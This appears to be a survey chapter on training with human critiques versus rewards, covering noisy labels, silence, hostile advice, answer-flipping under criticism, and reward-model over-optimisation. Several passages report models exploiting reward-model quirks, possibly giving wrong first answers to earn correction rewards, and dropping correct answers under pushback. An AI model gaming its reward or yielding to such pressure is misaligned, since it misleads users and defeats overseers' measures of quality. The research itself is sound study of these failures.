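Song and colleagues tested whether a policy that revises its answers benefits from the content of a critique or just from learning that it was wrong and trying again. If learning this were enough, there would be no reason to collect critiques, because the reward already indicates whether an answer is correct. They replaced each critique with a single sentence stating that the previous answer was correct or incorrect. The model still got its second attempt and its reward, so only the information in the feedback changed.

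Full critiques worked better on both Knights and Knaves and MATH500, for first answers and revisions. With two-turn GRPO on Knights and Knaves, however, the kind of feedback made little difference to first answers. This fits the earlier finding that practice at revising often does little to improve first answers, so a full critique is worth the effort only if the training method teaches the model to use the critique's content in its first answers.

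Song and colleagues' argument that rewards alone are too rare can be made more precise. Suppose a model solves a share $p$ of its problems and earns 1 for a success and 0 otherwise. Failures then contribute nothing to a basic policy-gradient estimate. Let $g$ be the contribution of a successful answer to one component of the gradient, with mean $m$ and root mean square $s$. Over all answers, the mean is $pm$ and, when $p$ is small, the standard deviation is about $\sqrt{p}\,s$. After $n$ answers, the ratio of signal to noise is

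$$\frac{p\,m}{\sqrt{p}\,s}\,\sqrt{n} = \frac{m}{s}\sqrt{np}$$

Since $m/s$ can't exceed 1, the signal can't match the noise unless $n$ is at least $1/p$. For the untrained model in the experiments, that is at least 17 attempts on Knights and Knaves ($p$ = 5.8%) and 29 on Shortest Path (3.4%), compared with 1,000 on Binary Matrix. A signal three times as large as the noise requires nine times as many attempts.

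The argument applies to the start of training. As the model improves, $p$ rises and the requirement falls. Even ordinary GRPO made some progress on Binary Matrix.

Counting only attempts also leaves out the human effort of writing critiques. Out of 1,000 attempts at Binary Matrix, about 999 fail. If people critiqued every failure at MINT's pace, the work would take 27 hours and cost about $900, while sampling 1,000 more answers would take only computing time. Human critiques would save money here only if a few of them could replace many attempts, which Song and colleagues did not test because a model wrote all of their critiques. This cost probably helps explain why so few recent methods use human critics.

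### Comparisons that don't hold across studies

The battle game used 33 labels and EnGRICH used 12,000 critiques, but this doesn't show that action labels are hundreds of times more efficient. The game's policy has 27 weights, which all five soldiers share, so one label affects every decision in every battle. A reward model has billions of weights and has to score everything from poems to code.

Experience has no common unit either. A Tetris game, a 150-millisecond step in Mountain Car and a sampled answer of a thousand tokens all count as experience, but they differ enormously in the resources they take and how much an agent can learn from them. Episode counts are useful only for comparing methods on the same task, and only if they include the episodes in which a person trained the agent.

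The reward models' average benchmark scores in the original papers are not comparable, because RM-NLHF and EnGRICH started from different base models and one of the seven benchmarks differs. The rerun in the EnGRICH paper is the fairer comparison. The training times are not comparable either, because a step covers 256 pairs in one paper and 64 in the other, and the graphics processors differ.

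## What happens when critiques or rewards are wrong

Trainers sometimes press the wrong button, stop responding or mislead on purpose, and rewards can also be wrong. The damage depends on how much weight the learner gives the faulty signal and whether it can use the other signal to detect the fault.

### Wrong and infrequent labels

Griffith and colleagues varied how often a simulated teacher labelled an action and how often its labels were right. In the table, 0 is the score of Bayesian Q-learning without labels and 1 is the maximum possible reward.

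| Actions labelled | Labels right | Game | Policy shaping | Action biasing | Control sharing | Reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | Pac-Man | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| 100% | 100% | Frogger | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 10% | 100% | Pac-Man | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| 10% | 100% | Frogger | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 50% | 80% | Pac-Man | 0.13 | 0.25 | −0.18 | 0.17 |
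| 50% | 80% | Frogger | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 100% | 55% | Pac-Man | −0.01 | −0.33 | −2.87 | −0.47 |
| 100% | 55% | Frogger | 0.02 | 0.05 | −0.32 | 0.00 |

(The paper's own table swaps the settings for the 10% and 55% conditions. The figures here follow its text.)

Rare but correct labels did no harm and usually helped a little. In Pac-Man, frequent labels that were barely better than chance gave much worse results than no labels, except with policy shaping. The harm was greatest with control sharing, because a single label on a choice gives the labels full control over it, and this control takes 1,000 further steps to fade. With a label after every action, it hardly fades at all.

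Policy shaping avoided the damage because the researchers gave it the teacher's true accuracy. At 55% accuracy, the agent nearly ignores each label. The other methods kept settings tuned for perfect labels. In a follow-up with action biasing in Pac-Man, making each label worth 1,000 points of reward helped when 80% of labels were right. At 55%, it did serious harm, and the best value was zero points. Much of policy shaping's advantage therefore comes from knowing how accurate the teacher is.

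### Trusting a teacher too much

In practice the learner has to guess that accuracy. Suppose a teacher's labels are right only 40% of the time but the learner assumes 90%. Ten labels on a good action will typically include four "good" and six "bad", a net count of −2. The policy-shaping formula then gives

$$\Pr(\text{good}) = \frac{0.9^{-2}}{0.9^{-2} + 0.1^{-2}} \approx 0.012$$

After 50 labels the typical net count is −10, and the probability falls to about 1 in 3.5 billion, so more labels make the learner surer of the wrong conclusion. A learner that knew the true figure of 40% would count negative labels as evidence for the action and positive labels as evidence against it. It would give the action a probability of 0.69 after ten labels and 0.98 after 50.

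More labels eventually correct an overconfident learner if more than 50% of them are right and their errors are independent. At 55%, the learner will still often be wrong early on. Griffith and colleagues even found that overestimating the labels' accuracy could help. When 80% of labels were right, the agent learned faster if it assumed 100% than if it assumed 80%, while assuming 55% removed nearly all the benefit of the labels. They warn that overestimates can still lead to a poor policy, especially when labels are rare. An agent that rules out an action after one mistaken label may never try it again, and so never receive a correction.

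People's average accuracy on simple tasks is far above 50%. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, estimated that 8.5% of labels from volunteers training a virtual dog were wrong, and 3.4% of those from paid online workers training a dog or a robot. But a teacher who is accurate on average can still misjudge a particular move every time.

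### Checking feedback against the reward

*Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback* (Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz) tested a simulated agent that had to put four objects in one bin and two in another. A program gave the agent correct feedback in some states and wrong feedback in the rest. The share of states with correct feedback ranged from 0% to 100%.

The REPaIR method filters feedback using the environment reward. For each piece of feedback on an action in a state, it records the highest total reward of any episode containing it, then rescales these totals from 0 to 1. Praise gets a trust score equal to the rescaled total, and criticism gets 1 minus that total. The filter keeps feedback with high trust, reverses feedback with very low trust and discards the rest.

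The researchers added the filter to control sharing, action biasing and policy shaping, with trust set to 0.8. They compared each filtered method with its unfiltered version at ten trust settings. When feedback was correct in 40% of states, the filtered version did better than eight of the ten unfiltered settings for control sharing and all ten for the other two methods. When feedback was perfect, it did worse than five settings for control sharing, six for action biasing and three for policy shaping.

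A small calculation suggests one reason why it can spoil good feedback. The best possible episode places six objects at a cost of 1 each and earns 100 for finishing, a total of 94. An agent that adds one object too many and takes it out again still earns 92. If the recorded totals run from −109 to 94, correct criticism of the wasted move gets a trust score of

$$1 - \frac{92 + 109}{94 + 109} \approx 0.01$$

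For control sharing and policy shaping, the filter reverses anything at or below 0.05, so it would turn this criticism into praise. A total for the whole episode is too coarse for judging one small mistake.

The experiment also provides little evidence about fading weights, because the unfiltered control-sharing and action-biasing agents lowered their weights by only 0.01% per episode, or about 1% over the whole run. At the 2% per episode that Knox and Stone used, the weights would have fallen by 87% in the same time.

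The filter also did not make very bad feedback useful. It beat plain Q-learning only when feedback was correct in at least 60% of states, or 80% with control sharing. In a test on a real robot arm, feedback came from a camera that the arm sometimes blocked. The filtered version scored 1,788, while policy shaping scored 1,680 with high trust and 1,027 with low trust. The differences were not statistically significant with five runs each.

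### What silence costs

A missing label can mean approval, disapproval or nothing at all. The seemingly safest choice, treating it as meaningless, discards information when the trainer consistently uses silence to show approval or disapproval.

In the first volunteer study by Loftin and colleagues, a Bayesian learner that ignored silence reached a completely correct policy in 53% of sessions. In the second study, described earlier, it did so in only 23%, less than half the rate of a version that inferred each trainer's habits. The rate probably fell partly because trainers in the second study relied more on silence. In about 75% of its sessions, the trainer began by mostly praising correct actions and ignoring mistakes, compared with 44% in the first. Among paid workers training a dog, 85% usually responded to both correct and incorrect actions, so ignoring silence would have done little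 harm.

Misinterpreting silence can do more harm. In the earlier example of a trainer who mostly praises, each silence should shift the odds against the action by a factor of about 4.6. A learner that expects the trainer to mostly punish would shift the odds in the action's favour by the same factor. After three silences for a wrong action, the learner's odds that the action is right would be about 95 times as high as before. With four possible actions, that would raise the probability from 25% to about 97%. Explicit punishment would correct this error, but this trainer rarely punishes.

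Treating silence as a reward of zero made little difference in the first study. Of two learners that averaged feedback as numbers, the one that counted silence as zero reached a completely correct policy in 19% of sessions, and the one that ignored silence did so in 17%. Both did far worse than the Bayesian learner, so how a learner used the explicit labels mattered more than how it treated silence.

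Telling teachers what silence means doesn't necessarily help either. Cederborg and colleagues first had all 26 teachers label Pac-Man games without instructions about silence. They then told half the teachers that the agent would take silence as approval, and the other half that it would take silence as disapproval.

| What teachers were told | Board 2 | Board 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about silence | 462 | 413 |
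| Silence means "good" | 447 | 371 |
| Silence means "bad" | 459 | 410 |
| (No teacher) | 426 | 354 |

The learner apparently ignored silence in this comparison. The "good" group was told to press the approval button only when sure that an action was the best one, so many approvals were probably missing from the data. When a teacher communicates through silence in this way, a learner that ignores it loses that information.

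Treating silence as disapproval also causes errors when most people never respond. For example, Meta's model for predicting heart reactions gave low scores to some appropriate refusals.

### Recovering from hostile advice

In *Learning From Explanations Using Sentiment and Advice in RL* (2017), Krening, Harrison and colleagues tested deliberately bad advice in a Mario game. Five participants each chose an action for every type of object, such as jumping to the right at a chasm. One of the researchers wrote advice intended to make the agent do as badly as possible.

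The agent follows each piece of advice a fixed number of times in every situation involving the object, for example the first 25 times it sees a coin to the upper right. Meanwhile, it learns action values from the game's reward. It then stops following the advice, so good advice continues to affect its behavior only if the action values learned while following it are high.

After 400 rounds of learning, agents with hostile advice fell into 34% of chasms, the same as agents with no advice. Agents with the best participant's advice fell into 16%. The hostile advice did no lasting damage in this experiment, although it wasted experience early on.

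Mediocre advice can be harder to recover from than bad advice. Suppose untried actions start with a value of 0. If the advised action is worth −10, every untried action looks better, and the agent soon tries the alternatives. If the advised action is worth 2 and the best action is worth 10, the agent keeps choosing the advised action until it happens to try the best one at random. Krening and colleagues saw this pattern when a coin was to Mario's upper right.

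The hostile adviser had only one chance to do harm, because the advice was fixed before training. An adviser who could watch the agent and add new advice could renew the damage each time the old advice expired. The agent's recovery also depends on a reward that exposes the bad advice.

### Criticism of a correct answer

A language model can also give up a correct answer because a user questions it. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ReCrit* with multiple-choice science questions. The model answers, receives a comment and answers again. The comments come from templates rather than people. Each one opposes the answer, supports it or neutrally asks the model to check it. The comments contain no scientific information, so their tone doesn't indicate whether the answer is right.

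Even Qwen3-max, which is much larger than the models trained in the paper, changed a correct answer to a wrong one on 7.0% of biology questions and corrected a wrong answer on only 4.7%. The paper's results table gives the 7.0% as a share of all questions, though its introduction describes it as a share of the initially correct answers. Since 51.2% of the first answers were correct, the model changed about 14% of those to wrong ones.

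A reward for the final answer alone gives the same score to a model that corrects a mistake and one that was right all along. ReCrit's reward depends on both answers:

| First answer | Second answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| wrong | right | 1.0 |
| right | right | 0.6 |
| wrong | wrong | −0.1 |
| right | wrong | −1.0 |

These rewards make changing an answer riskier. Let $q$ be the chance that the first answer is right, and suppose that changing it always turns a wrong answer into a right one and a right answer into a wrong one. Changing then earns more on average than keeping if

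$$(1-q) - q > 0.6q - 0.1(1-q)$$

which holds for $q$ below 0.41. With a reward for the final answer alone, the threshold is 0.5. (GRPO's normalisation complicates this, because it compares answers with different starting points.)

A model could exploit the reward by giving a wrong first answer and then correcting it, which earns more than two right answers. Training focuses on the second answer, which limits the incentive to do this. First-answer accuracy shows no consistent sign of exploitation: it fell from 39.2% to 37.9% for the 4-billion-parameter model and rose from 45.3% to 46.6% for the 9-billion-parameter model.

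Accuracy after the comment rose from 38.2% to 51.5% for the smaller model and from 45.4% to 55.6% for the larger one. Critique-GRPO, which trains on revisions but doesn't reward the change between answers, reached 41.7% and 48.9%. The table shows how the larger model's results, in percentages of questions, changed as the researchers added parts of the method.

| Version | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Right after the comment |
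|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.8 | 2.7 | 45.4 |
| Reward for the final answer | 3.9 | 3.7 | 45.0 |
| Reward for the change between answers | 7.5 | 3.3 | 50.1 |
| With adjusted weights for the four outcomes | 7.3 | 2.2 | 51.2 |
| With more weight on the second answer | 8.1 | 1.7 | 53.0 |
| With a final answer module | 13.5 | 4.6 | 55.6 |

Rewarding only the final answer increased good and bad changes to answers about equally. ReCrit's reward separated the two, and before the last step the model corrected more wrong answers and abandoned fewer correct ones than the untrained model did.

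The last step reversed part of that progress. A separate model reads the question and the candidate answers, reasons briefly and picks the final option. Xu and colleagues present this step mainly as a way to make the output consistent, but it probably re-answers some questions, since it adds both corrections and errors. As a result, the complete system changes correct answers to wrong ones more often than the untrained model does. For the smaller model, the share of correct first answers lost rose from 3.6% to 14.6%. The complete system is still more accurate overall because it corrects many more wrong answers.

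The penalty for staying wrong can also backfire if it is too large. Raising it from 0 to 0.1 increased corrections from 3.5% to 5.1%, but at 0.4, corrections fell sharply and the model abandoned correct answers more often. It had apparently learned to change answers for the sake of changing them.

The test covers social pressure more than misleading arguments, and a detailed but false critique could be harder to resist than "are you sure?" ReCrit also needs questions with known answers to compute its reward.

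### Pushing a reward model too far

ReCrit and REPaIR both depend on a trustworthy reward. A learned reward model is only an approximation, and its errors matter more the harder a policy optimises it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in 2023 by using a stronger reward model as the standard of quality. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they found that optimising against an imperfect reward model can eventually lower performance as scored by the stronger one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes the growing gap between the two models' scores as a measure of how far the policy is exploiting the imperfect model's quirks.

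The formula for the optimal policy under a drift penalty, given at the start, shows why quality can rise before it falls. Suppose the starting model writes three kinds of answer:

- ordinary answers, 89.9% of the total, with a score and true quality of 1;
- good answers, 10%, with a score and true quality of 1.5;
- exploits, 0.1%, with a score of 2 and a true quality of 0.

Lowering the drift penalty's weight $\beta$ lets the policy pursue the score harder.

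| $\beta$ | Share of exploits | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| starting model | 0.1% | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| 0.2 | 6.6% | 1.33 | 1.20 |
| 0.1 | 58% | 1.78 | 0.61 |
| 0.05 | 99.5% | 2.00 | 0.01 |

At first the policy mostly finds more good answers. Then the exploits take over, and the score keeps rising while quality collapses.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a real exploit of a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The paper compares the policy's internal activations for eight over-optimised and eight normal answers and finds clear differences. Its method gives the reward model information about the policy's internal state so that it can adapt as the policy changes. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) instead looks for answers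 that are outliers in the reward model's internal representation, which developers can use to decide when to stop training.

Most other defences either limit how far the policy drifts or make the reward model more robust, for example by combining several reward models. *PIRA* (2025) notes that limiting drift often leaves some of the model's potential unused, and that combining reward models gives only partial protection.

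### Can critiques catch the error?

None of these defences uses human critiques, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* lists critiques only as a direction for future research. In principle, critiques could help a great deal. In the example above with $\beta = 0.1$, a critique that takes half a point off every exploit's score would cut the exploits' share from 58% to 0.9% and raise average quality from 0.61 to 1.46. The exploits would still score as highly as the good answers, but they would be rare because the starting model seldom writes them.

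The evidence is indirect. The R-Align experiments link a reward model's flawed reasons to a policy's collapse, but don't prove that one caused the other. In EvoHIL, the people operating the robots correct a success classifier that would otherwise keep rewarding failures. OpenAI launched the GPT-4o update despite its expert testers' doubts, so detecting a fault is not enough if the critique doesn't influence the decision.

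Models can also learn to exploit critiques, as happened when RM-NLHF rewarded recall of human arguments. A direct test would be to train policies well past the point where answer quality starts to fall, with and without fresh human critiques, and have people who didn't write the critiques judge the answers.

### How the mechanisms fail

A method that protects against bad critiques often does so by trusting the reward, which makes it vulnerable when the reward is wrong.

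| Mechanism | Wrong critiques, sound reward | Sound critiques, faulty reward |
|---|---|---|
| Fading weight | early harm, then recovery if the agent still explores | early protection, then the reward's errors take over |
| Fixed weight | lasting bias | lasting but limited correction |
| Policy shaping | experience gradually outweighs the labels | experience gradually outweighs the labels |
| Weight chosen by reward | the search can drop the critiques | the search can drop the critiques |
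| REPaIR's filter | removes or reverses much of the bad feedback | can remove or reverse good feedback |
| Outcome gating | a critique can't rescue a wrong verdict | a mislabelled verdict cancels a sound critique |
| Standing instructions | mistakes last until the person corrects them | the instructions hold wherever they apply |

Suppose an agent uses action biasing with a weight that starts at 100 and falls by 2% per episode. The approval model scores one action 1 point higher than another, while the learned values favor the second action by 5 points. The agent takes the first action for 149 episodes, until the weight drops below 5, and then switches to the second. The switch corrects a mistake if the trainer was wrong, but causes one if the reward was wrong. It happens at the same time in both cases because the weight depends only on the number of episodes, not on which signal is wrong.

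REPaIR's filter could perform worse when the reward is faulty. An action that exploits the reward leads to a high total reward, so correct criticism of that action gets a low trust score. The filter may then reverse the criticism and encourage the exploit.

Krening and Feigh take the opposite approach. They point out that an agent may follow a person's instructions at first but eventually learn a policy that only maximises reward, leaving the person feeling ignored. Their agent therefore always follows the latest instruction in the states it covers and learns from reward elsewhere. A faulty reward can't override a good instruction, but the agent also keeps following a wrong instruction until someone replaces it.

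No weighting of critiques and rewards helps if both have the same fault. Annotators who like apologies may choose apologetic answers when they compare pairs and praise the apologies when they write critiques. The reward model and the critiques would then agree, and a method that treats agreement as a sign of reliability would rely on them more.
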